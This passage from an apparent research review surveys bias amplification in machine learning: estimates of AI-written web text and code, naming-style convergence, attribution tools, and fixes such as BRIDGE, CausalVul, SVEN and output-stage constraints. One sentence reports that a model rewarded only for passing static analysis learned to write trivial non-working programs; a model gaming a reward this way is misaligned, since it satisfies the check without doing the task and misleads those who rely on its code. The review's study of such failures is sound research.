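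Keeping the human data may prevent collapse without preventing bias amplification. Taori and Hashimoto kept all of it and added more in every round, yet their imSitu models still labelled at least 95% of the people as women. If the old human data remain but nobody adds more, the more exact version of their limit rises slowly with the size of the corpus. It reaches about 3.3 times the initial error when model output is nine times as large as the human data.

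### AI-written text in public sources

The limit depends on how much of the new material comes from models. After correcting for false alarms and missed AI text, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that 24% of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 collection contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most central ones, so a corpus that favours well-known sites should contain less AI text.

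Other estimates differ considerably. ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing* reports that the Pew Research Center found clear signs of AI in only 10% of English-language pages in a July 2026 sample. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* gives a figure of 35% for pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Pew did not correct for detector errors, and Visokay and colleagues excluded very short pages, so the increase in AI-written pages is more certain than their exact share.

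The share is higher for new articles. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an estimate from Graphite, a marketing firm, that AI has written about half of new English-language articles since early 2025. For a half-and-half mix, the formula above gives a limit of twice the initial error. But the formula assumes that all the output comes from the latest model, whereas AI text on the web comes from many models and people often edit it.

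The evidence on Wikipedia is patchier. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, detectors flagged more than 5% of newly created English articles as AI-generated, at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of older ones. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* estimates the impact of LLMs at about 1% in certain categories. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that English Wikipedia banned chatbot text in March 2026. In Wiki Education's student programme, the flagged share of added text peaked in spring 2025, then fell to just above 10% after staff began to intervene. Most of the flagged text was in drafts and exercises, so the figure is not an estimate for published articles.

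Stack Overflow also bans AI answers, and *SOGPTSpotter* (2026) describes a detector that helped its moderators find and remove some. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compares Reddit communities that give practical advice with hobby communities. Between 2021–22 and 2024–25, the share of AI-written posts rose by two to three percentage points more in the advice communities. Comments, which contain the answers, showed no such difference. The comparison cannot detect an equal increase in both kinds of community, so the total share of AI posts could be higher.

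### AI-written code

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions on GitHub. They estimated that by December 2024 AI wrote 30.1% of new functions from programmers in the US and 11.7% of those from programmers in China. Their US estimate for 2020 was close to zero, as expected.

*An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied a detector of AI-written code to eight active projects and found that the share of code flagged as AI-written fell between 2021 and 2025. AI coding tools spread rapidly during those years, so the detector was probably responding to something other than AI authorship.

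Most figures for 2025 and 2026 instead rely on traces left by coding agents, such as a credit in a commit message. Robbes and Matricon (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, estimated that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had used an agent. The estimate doesn't measure how much of the code agents wrote. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) reports that the number of adopters grew sharply in early 2026.

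*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found that, in projects with at least one commit credited to an agent, agents' share of commits rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026, excluding ordinary bots. The true share is probably much higher, because many tools leave no trace in commits. The paper's two latest snapshots contain about 1.7 million commits from Claude Code, while *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) found 7.8 million over a similar period. In open-source AI research projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in 17% of proposed changes by mid-2026, and also calls this a minimum.

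None of these figures gives the share of all new public code that AI wrote in 2026. The share is probably substantial, given the 2024 estimate and the growth in agents since then.

Published code may also be less flawed than the raw output examined in an audit, because people test code and reject some of it before publishing. Khosravani and Mockus found that programmers undid 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of human ones. Human bug fixes came immediately after Claude Code's commits to the same file only a third as often as expected, but agents may fix many of their own bugs, which this measure would miss. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that human review declined as AI use grew, so people may now filter out fewer mistakes.

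### Convergence in public repositories

If many programmers use the same few models, their code might become more alike. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (Tamura and Tsugawa, 2026) measures this for the names of functions, parameters and variables in six programming languages. It compares projects that started in the same quarter, using 27 features of the names, such as length and capitalisation. The average difference between Python projects fell by about 20% between early 2023 and late 2025. It also fell recently in the other languages, though at different times.

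Projects that mentioned an AI tool in their commits followed the usual conventions more closely. In Python, 80.2% of their function names used underscores between words, compared with 73.2% in other projects. In Java, 85.6% used capital letters inside the name, compared with 77.8%. This is consistent with amplification of a majority style, but the two groups may have differed before they used AI. Only 4% of the new Python projects mentioned such a tool, so those projects alone could not have caused a 20% decline. Unrecorded use of AI might have contributed.

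*code_transformed* (2025) also found that GitHub code is becoming more like model-written code, with fewer single-letter names and fewer names ending in digits. It concludes only that models may be influencing human style.

Library choices show less sign of convergence, despite the narrow preferences that audits found in some models. Daniotti and colleagues estimated that programmers who used AI for 30% of their code tried 2.2% more new libraries and 3.5% more new combinations of libraries. However, each programmer can use a wider range of libraries while programmers as a whole concentrate on the same popular ones. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* found that only 1.3% of agents' proposed changes added a new dependency, so agents may have little effect on which libraries people use in existing projects. A better test of convergence would compare each library's share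 of new projects from year to year.

### Why a later trend may have another cause

A change after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 may come from a trend that was already under way. Ibrahim and Zaki found that posts in Reddit communities for casual questions fell by 18.3% relative to hobby communities, a statistically significant drop. But the casual-question communities had already been shrinking by about 18% a year. When the researchers repeated their analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, they found false effects as large as those in published studies.

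A measuring method can also create an apparent trend. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, tested a popular similarity measure that converts each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. When applied to 575,000 Stack Exchange answers, it suggested that answers on technical sites had become more alike after ChatGPT. The same increase appeared when the researchers replaced every answer with a random one of similar length. Answers had become longer, and the measure rates longer texts as more similar regardless of their content. ChatGPT might have made the answers longer, but the increase in measured similarity was not evidence that their content had converged.

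The naming study does not have this problem, but the timing of the changes it found is uncertain. Tamura and Tsugawa grouped projects by start date and examined the code as it stood in 2025 or 2026, so older projects had had longer to change. New style-checking tools or a different mix of programmers could also have made names more uniform. AI influence is most plausible for Python, where naming diversity had been fairly stable for years before it fell. In JavaScript, diversity had already declined once before AI assistants became common, and then recovered.

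These studies measure how much AI material people publish and whether some habits have become more uniform. They do not measure whether a particular bias, such as the share of insecure database queries, has grown from one real corpus to the next because of model output. For now, that growth is a prediction from theory and small experiments. Testing it would require comparing successive corpora with and without their AI-written material, using the same filters and measuring the same bias in each.

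## Trials of methods to detect and counter amplification

Developers who want to stop a bias from growing first have to find it. The most direct way is to compare how often a pattern appears in the training data and in the model's output, which requires access to the data and software that can search it.

### Searching an open corpus

*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) introduced WIMBD, a toolkit for analysing and searching large text corpora. The researchers applied it to ten corpora totalling more than 35 terabytes, including The Stack and the English-captioned part of LAION-5B. One tool reads every document and tallies features such as its length, its web domain or the demographic groups it mentions alongside positive and negative words. Another indexes the documents, so a researcher can quickly find, for example, every document that contains both "nurse" and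 "he". The researchers used a machine with 224 processors and 882 gigabytes of memory, plus a cluster for the index.

About half of the captions in LAION were duplicates, and so were about half of the documents in RedPajama, an open recreation of the training data for Meta's first Llama model. As with copied code, counts from such a corpus are a fair baseline for measuring amplification only if they include the same duplicates that the model trained on.

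A word search also misses a lot. It does not show whether "her" refers to the doctor or the patient, and it cannot find insecure database queries that use unfamiliar variable names. Researchers still have to read or analyse a sample of the matches.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts from the output instead. The tool compares a reply from the open model OLMo 2 with all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training data, including post-training data. It uses a sorted index to find the longest passages that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the most unusual passages, at most one for every 20 tokens in the reply, and shows up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical reply.

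OLMoTrace is useful for finding a possible source of an output but not for measuring amplification. It shows at most ten documents per passage, so an insecure line of code that appears in ten files looks the same as one that appears in 10,000. Liu and colleagues also warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the output.

Exact matching works poorly for code because a model can copy a function and rename its variables. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) address this with a two-step search in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*. A small model turns each piece of code into a list of numbers, which is used to retrieve the 100 snippets most similar to the query. A plagiarism detector then ranks these by how many short fragments they share with the query. In a test on 100,000 snippets from The Stack v2, with some names replaced by random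 strings, the method matched the plagiarism detector alone on 30-token queries and beat it by up to 5.4% on longer ones. It was also much faster on large collections.

The queries in that test were pieces of the corpus with altered names, so each had a known source. Code that a model writes may have no single source or may combine many. Gurioli and colleagues do not treat a match as proof of memorisation. Their method also requires access to the training data.

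### Attributing an output to training examples

Influence functions estimate whether a training example made an output more likely, even if the two share no text. The standard formula is:

influence = −∇L(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(example)

L is the training penalty, and each ∇L shows how the penalty for that text changes as the model's weights change. H measures how sharply the penalty over the whole training set curves around the final weights. A negative result means counting the example more heavily in training would have made the output more likely.

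H has a row and a column for every weight, so a 7-billion-parameter model would need 49 quintillion entries, and researchers approximate it instead. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) describes earlier work that scaled the method to models with 52 billion parameters, partly by calculating influence only for training examples that shared enough words with the output. This shortcut discards examples that influenced the output but share few of its words, which a text search would also miss.

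Methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training examples often disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 such methods on seven fine-tuned language models. Some used gradients of the loss, while others used the model's internal activity, similarity scores from a separate model, or shared words. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately on which examples mattered, while those that used different kinds agreed little, and how much they agreed depended on the task. A developer who relies on one method could therefore blame the wrong part of the corpus for a model's bias.

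Retraining without the suspected examples is a better check, but it takes a lot of computing time. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to validate its attributions this way, equivalent to running one graphics processor for nearly eight months.

Even with perfect attribution, researchers would still have to compare the rates in a model's output and its training data to measure amplification. If one model wrote insecure queries as often as they appear in its training data, and another wrote them twice as often, both models' insecure queries might trace back to the same files.

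### Testing pairs that differ in one respect

When researchers can't access a model's training data, they can give the model two inputs that differ in only one respect and compare its answers. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a crowd worker's version in standard American English. Three models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness.

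When the models rated each tweet separately, they gave the standard versions higher scores for positive traits and lower scores for negative ones. Most differences were small to moderate. For articulateness, the average difference was 0.59 to 0.69 times the standard deviation of the differences. When the models rated both tweets together, the differences generally grew, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. "Amplification" in the paper's title refers to this increase. The study does not compare the models with their training data.

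This method depends on how well the pairs match. A crowd worker who rewrites a tweet may also change its tone, and the model could respond to the tone. Kondapally and colleagues also report the average size of the differences, ignoring their direction. That figure would be above zero even if the model favoured each dialect equally often at random.

Paired tests can also reveal spurious features in code. In *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection* (2024), Rahman, Ceka and colleagues altered functions without changing their behaviour. In one example, a detector based on CodeBERT gave a function with a memory leak a 95% probability of being vulnerable, but only 23% after the researchers renamed its variables. The table shows CodeBERT's results on BigVul.

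| Change to the test functions | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.36 |
| Random variable names | 0.32 |
| Variable names typical of the opposite class | 0.21 |
| Random code that never runs | 0.35 |
| Calls typical of the opposite class, in code that never runs | 0.10 |
| Both targeted changes | 0.06 |

The "opposite class" means that the researchers gave vulnerable functions names common in safe training functions, and vice versa. A developer who tried only random changes would have concluded that the detector was fairly robust. To find the weakness, the researchers needed the training data to work out which names were misleading, and testers without that data would have to guess.

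### How data problems relate to faulty code

Finding a bias does not show which change to the data would reduce it. He and colleagues found 12 kinds of relationship between training data and generated code in the papers they reviewed, and a paper can count towards more than one kind.

| Problem in the training data | Reported problem in the output | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tasks, languages, libraries or periods | Worse code in those areas | 22 |
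| Uneven mixture of languages, libraries or tasks | Uneven quality | 17 |
| Incorrect or obsolete code | Incorrect code | 14 |
| Noisy or mismatched descriptions | Incorrect, insecure or unclear code | 11 |
| Vulnerable code | Vulnerable code | 10 |
| Licensed, private or harmful content | Copying, leaks or harmful content | 6 |
| Inefficient code | Inefficient code | 4 |
| Duplicates | Wrong, repetitive or truncated answers | 3 |
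| Overlap with test questions | Worse results on unfamiliar tasks | 3 |
| Poor input checks and error handling | Fragile programs or weak tests | 2 |
| Unclear names and comments | Code that is hard to read | 2 |
| Poor structure | Code that is hard to maintain | 1 |

The counts show how much attention researchers have paid to each relationship, not how strong it is. The one paper on structure, for example, measured poor design in generated code and only suggested uncurated public code as the cause.

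Few of the studies isolated one property of the data, so it is often hard to tell what caused their results. One experiment removed whole tasks from a training set, which reduced both the variety and the amount of data. In another, a combination of changes improved every model tested, but two of those changes had no significant overall effect when the researchers tried them separately.

### Changing the training data

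Deduplication can reduce a bias or increase it. Suppose a corpus contains 900 copies of one insecure login function and 100 different safe ones. Keeping only one of the copies cuts the insecure share from 90% to about 1%. But if the 900 copies are of a safe function from a popular tutorial, and 100 programmers have each written a different insecure one, deduplication raises the insecure share from 10% to about 99%.

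The evidence on deduplication is also thin. The three papers on duplicates that He and colleagues reviewed concern wrong, repetitive or truncated answers, not whether a skew grew. In one of them, training on a selected 30% to 40% of the examples worked slightly better than training on all of them. The selection removed noisy examples as well as repetitive ones, so the improvement may not have come from removing duplicates.

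Replacing outdated files with their repaired versions is more clearly beneficial, because it removes a known bug and keeps the rest of the file. Jahanshahi and Mockus's figures imply that roughly 3% of The Stack v2 is code with bugs that have already been repaired elsewhere, which replacement could correct. However, their method of finding the repaired versions can fail when someone has edited a file after copying it. Retraining a model on the repaired corpus would show how much replacement helps. The benefit may be modest, since models in the tracing study of Java bugs still wrote the bug more often than the fix when only the fix appeared in the corpus.

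Rebalancing changes how often each group or pattern appears. It did not reliably help with images, where models could still use unlabelled clues after researchers balanced the labels. For code, the best mixture depends on the task. He and colleagues describe an experiment in which performance rose and then fell as the share of training examples using a single programming interface increased, peaking at a ratio of 8:2.

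When a group is very small, there may be too few examples to rebalance. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in software that marks short science answers by 13- and 14-year-olds in California. Human markers had scored the answers 0, 1 or 2. About 14% of the answers came from students still learning English, and a median of only 3.76% of those students' answers received the top score.

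High-scoring answers from English learners made up less than 1% of the total, so the model mostly learned what a top answer looks like from other students. The study measures amplification as the gap between the two groups' rates of top scores in the model's marks, minus the same gap in the human marks. This is equal to:

(U₁ − D₁) − (U₂ − D₂)

U is the share of a group's answers that the model wrongly raises to the top score, and D is the share that it wrongly marks down from it. Group 2 is the English learners, and group 1 is everyone else. Amplification occurs if the model's mistakes favour group 1 on balance.

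The researchers chose five questions with about 200,000 answers each and trained on only 1% of the usual training set, to imitate a question with little data. This left roughly 5 to 26 high-scoring answers from English learners per question. They then added 20 more in one of four ways:

- Real answers from the unused data.
- Repeated copies of the existing answers.
- Paraphrases of the existing answers by GPT-4o.
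- BRIDGE answers, for which GPT-4o took the scientific content of another student's top answer and rewrote it in the style of an English learner. A second model discarded the least realistic ones.

The table gives the average amplification over ten training runs, in percentage points.

| Question | Nothing added | Real answers | Copies | Paraphrases | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.82 | −0.14 |
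| 2 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 1.21 | 1.32 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 2.23 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.31 | 1.19 | 1.42 | 0.50 |
| Average | 1.19 | 0.90 | 1.17 | 1.31 | 0.67 |

BRIDGE cut average amplification by 44% and changed accuracy by no more than about 0.2 percentage points. Copies and paraphrases helped little or not at all, probably because they added no new content. BRIDGE did not reduce amplification on question 4, and the paper reports statistically significant improvements only for questions that started with more amplification, such as 1 and 5. Many of the differences in the table are about as large as the variation between training runs, so BRIDGE's advantage over real answers may be due to chance.

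The method relies on GPT-4o to change the style of an answer without changing its scientific content. Every synthetic answer automatically received the top score, so any that lost content would have been mislabelled in the training data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may not suit tests in which language is part of the skill being assessed. They also trained and tested on the same questions, so it is unclear whether a model would treat English learners more fairly on new questions.

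### Changing the training method

Developers can give more weight to the group with the highest error instead of adding examples. This minimises the largest error of any group, rather than the average error as in ordinary training.

In the earlier example with one feature and two groups, ordinary training gave squared errors of 0.22 and 0.44. Minimising the larger error raises the multiplier from 1.33 to 1.41 and gives both groups an error of 0.34. The disadvantaged group's error falls by 0.10, while the average error rises only from 0.333 to 0.343.

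Giving extra weight to the group with the highest training error works less well for a large network that can memorise its training examples. Every group's training error then approaches zero, so the method has no worst group to favour, even if one group does badly on new data. Developers have to limit memorisation, for example by stopping training early. Duplicating the English learners' answers, a simple way to give them extra weight, barely changed average amplification.

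Developers can also train a model to ignore what a shortcut already predicts. They first build a biased model that can use only the shortcut, such as the classifier that read hypotheses without their premises. They then multiply the main model's probabilities by the biased model's while training the main model, and discard the biased model after training.

The toy dataset of 80 painters and non-painters shows why this can work. A model that knows only a person's gender gives the right answer a probability of 75% for the 60 typical people and 25% for the 20 exceptions. With that model's help, the main model starts with an error of 0.25 on each typical person and 0.75 on each exception. The errors total 15 for each group and cancel out because they push the main model's use of gender in opposite directions. The main model therefore gains nothing by learning the link between gender and painting,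 and has to rely on brushes and easels instead.

The method's effect on accuracy depends on where people use the model. If the main model learns no clue to replace gender, its accuracy is 50% on both the original and the reversed photographs, while a model that uses gender gets 75% on the original photographs and 25% on the reversed ones. Developers must also know what the shortcut is, and the model will lose accuracy if the shortcut turns out to be a legitimate clue.

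#### Causal training of vulnerability detectors

Rahman and colleagues used a related idea in CausalVul, a method for making vulnerability detectors less dependent on names. During training, the detector receives a full description of one function and a shallow description of another. The second function has the same label and shares misleading names with the first, which encourages the detector to learn about names from the shallow description. To classify a new function, CausalVul combines its full description with the shallow descriptions of 40 random training functions and averages the results:

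P(vulnerable | do(function)) = Σ P(vulnerable | function, M) × P(M)

M is a shallow description, and "do" is notation from causal statistics for setting a variable directly, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. In theory, averaging cancels out the misleading names. This works only if the full description contains real evidence of the flaw, which the researchers assume but do not verify.

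CausalVul improved results on data like the training set. With the best settings, CodeBERT's F1 rose from 0.61 to 0.66 on Devign and from 0.38 to 0.41 on BigVul. CausalVul also usually helped on functions with misleading names or calls. One model's F1 on Devign functions with misleading calls rose from 0.35 to 0.57, though another's fell from 0.47 to 0.35 under one variant of the method.

The paper also reports gains of up to 200% on unfamiliar data, but the scores remained very low.

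| Training data | Test data | F1, ordinary training | F1, CausalVul | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | BigVul | 0.10–0.11 | 0.11–0.13 | 0.11 |
| BigVul | Devign | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.21 | about 0.65 |

The 200% gain is a rise from 0.07 to 0.21. A program that labelled every function vulnerable would have scored about three times as high as CausalVul on that test, and about the same on the other. Removing the influence of two kinds of names therefore did not make the detectors useful on unfamiliar projects. Other spurious features and the many wrong labels in both datasets probably remained a problem.

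#### Counterfactual fine-tuning for dialect

To reduce dialect bias, Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to give the dialect and standard English versions of a tweet the same scores. As targets, they used the scores the model had originally given the standard English version, because those were generally more favourable.

The method reduced the average gap for half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately. The paper's introduction lists intelligence and articulateness among the traits that improved, but its results section reports that the gap widened for both. When the model compared two tweets side by side, the gap narrowed for four traits and widened for eight. The model had learned from scores for single tweets, and the benefit did not carry over reliably to comparisons, which are closer to how an employer might rank applicants.

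Prompting the model to be fair sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, especially in side-by-side comparisons. But the results depended on the prompt's wording and varied from run to run.

#### Tuning for secure code

Developers can also steer a coding model towards secure code without changing its weights. SVEN, one of the methods that He and colleagues reviewed, does this by learning a string of numbers called a prefix. Its developers trained it on about 1,600 examples of security fixes that they had checked by hand. This produced more secure code, and code that worked more often, than training on an unchecked set about 19 times as large. Many commits that fix a vulnerability also contain unrelated changes, so SVEN probably learned irrelevant edits from the larger set.

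Another method, REAL, uses reinforcement learning to reward code that passes its tests and in which static analysers find no faults. When the researchers rewarded the model only for passing the static analysis, it learned to write trivial programs that did not work. A security reward needs a test of usefulness alongside it, because an empty function has no vulnerabilities.

Tuning for one property can harm another even when the training examples are sensible. In one study, fine-tuning made two open models invent software package names less often but lowered their scores on HumanEval. Gains are also hard to judge when the same analyser guides the training and supplies the final score, as in the experiments on cleaned code.

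Recent audits suggest that better tuning could still improve models considerably. In tests by Wu and colleagues, a one-sentence reminder nearly doubled the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions that both worked and were secure, so training might lead the model to produce such solutions without a reminder. Even with the reminder, more than half of its solutions did not work or were insecure, and fixing those may require new knowledge or better testing.

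### Changing the output

Developers can correct a model's answers without retraining it. Zhao and colleagues proposed the first such method for bias amplification in 2017, along with their measurements. It labels a whole batch of images together and looks for the labels with the highest total score that also keep the gender ratio for each activity close to a chosen target:

maximise Σ f(yᵢ, i), subject to b* − γ ≤ men / (men + women) ≤ b* + γ

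Here f is the model's score for assigning labels yᵢ to image i, b* is the target share of men for an activity, and γ is the permitted deviation from b*. The researchers set b* to the share in the training data and γ to five percentage points.

Testing every combination of labels for thousands of images would be impossible, so the method uses Lagrangian relaxation, which replaces each limit with an adjustable penalty, λ:

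1. All penalties start at zero, and the model labels each image separately.
2. The program checks the gender ratio for every activity. If a ratio breaks a limit, the program raises the penalty for that limit in proportion to the violation. If the ratio is within the limit, the program lowers the penalty, but never below zero.
3. The model labels the images again, subtracting the penalties from its scores. The process repeats until every ratio is within its limits or the program has completed 100 rounds.

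For cooking, men made up 33% of the training images, so their share of the predictions must be at least 28%. As a formula, this limit is 0.28 × (men + women) − men ≤ 0. Labelling a cook as a man lowers the left side by 0.72, and labelling the cook as a woman raises it by 0.28. A penalty of λ therefore raises the score for "man" relative to "woman" by λ in every cooking image. As λ increases, the labels change first in the images where the model was least certain of the cook's gender.

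| Test set | Amplification before | Amplification after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| imSitu | 0.042 | 0.025 | 24.14% | 24.01% |
| MS-COCO | 0.040 | 0.021 | 45.40% | 45.38% |

The method removed 40% to 48% of the amplification with almost no loss of accuracy, but it often failed to bring bias within the margin it set. On imSitu, 102 of the 212 activities were still outside that margin, down from 149. The share of cooks predicted to be men rose only from 16% to 20%.

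The adjusted cut-off that Wang and Russakovsky tested on MS-COCO was much simpler than the 2017 method and removed nearly all of the amplification. The 2017 method's five-point margin probably explains part of the difference, because that method stops adjusting predictions for an activity once its ratio is within the margin.

The larger weakness is that the method assumes new images have the same gender ratios as the training set. If half of the cooks in a new collection are men, a model that labelled them all correctly would exceed the 38% limit on men. The program would then relabel some of the men as women. The method also needs a large batch of images, and one person's label can depend on who appears in the other images.

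#### Decoding and retrieval

Sampling at a temperature of 1 avoids the amplification that comes from always choosing the most likely answer. But when a model writes code, that amplification helps if the safe pattern is the more likely one. If a model gives a safe pattern a 60% probability and an insecure one 40%, sampling produces the insecure pattern 40% of the time, while always choosing the most likely option produces only the safe one.

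Developers can instead check the code as the model writes it. RobGen, described by He and colleagues, uses a trained checker to detect when a program needs a safeguard, such as a test for missing input. It made Java programs more robust by the study's measures but took 33% to 198% longer. It also needs the model's token probabilities, which developers of closed models may not provide.

Adding a library's documentation to the prompt can make up for a shortage of examples in the training data. In one test, this helped models use rare programming interfaces, but for common ones, a poor search tool supplied distracting pages and lowered accuracy by 39 percentage points. Looking up documentation only when the model seemed to need it reduced this loss.

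#### Static analysis and repair

A static analyser can check finished code, and the model can then be prompted to repair any faults found. This works with closed models and requires no knowledge of the training corpus, so it is often the easiest remedy for someone who only uses a coding assistant.

Its success depends on what the analyser can find. In one study that He and colleagues cite, an analyser with 189 rules found 79% of the insecure patterns it was designed to detect, and 96% of its warnings were correct. If 30% of a model's programs contained such a pattern and the model repaired every one that the analyser found, about 6% of the programs would still contain one. Flaws that the rules don't cover would also remain.

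According to the review, specific warnings help more than vague ones, repairs can introduce new faults, and most of the improvement comes in the early rounds. A program can replace obsolete function calls with their successors, as long as somebody keeps the list of replacements up to date.

### Choosing a target

A common objection to these methods is that a model with no amplification can still be badly biased. The 2017 algorithm's target is for men to be 33% of cooks because that was their share in the training images, but nobody chose those images to represent the world. BRIDGE's measure similarly treats the human markers' scores as correct. If the markers were unfair to English learners, a model with no amplification would be just as unfair.

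This is a good objection to always using the corpus as the target, but it does not affect the methods themselves. In the formula of Zhao and colleagues, b* can be any ratio, so a developer could set it to 50%, or to the ratio found in employment statistics or in a sample of correctly labelled new images.

The right target depends on what the model is for. When software labels existing photographs, its labels should match the people in them, whatever the training ratio was. When a model simulates survey answers, they should match those of the population it represents. A model that writes code should introduce no vulnerabilities, so reproducing an insecure habit at the rate found in the training data is a failure, and reproducing it less often is only a partial success. Amplification can be desirable when the majority pattern is the safe one.

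Dialect bias is a harder case because it is unclear what the correct score is, even though most people would agree that two tweets with the same meaning should get the same score for intelligence. Kondapally and colleagues used the scores for standard English as the correct answers in training, though they state that they did not intend to make standard English the norm. They could instead have averaged the two scores, but that would have built some of the penalty for African American English into the target.

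He et al. reach a similar conclusion about code. They advise developers to match the mix of training data to the languages, libraries and tasks that users will need, because no single balance worked best across the studies. A company that maintains old software may want a model that handles obsolete functions well, while a start-up would want one that avoids them.

No fixed ratio in a general-purpose model's training data can be right for every request, including requests for pictures. A user who asks for surgeons in a 1950s hospital and one who asks for surgeons in a careers brochure may reasonably expect different proportions of women. Rebalancing the corpus would change both sets of pictures, whereas a correction at the output stage can use a different target for each.
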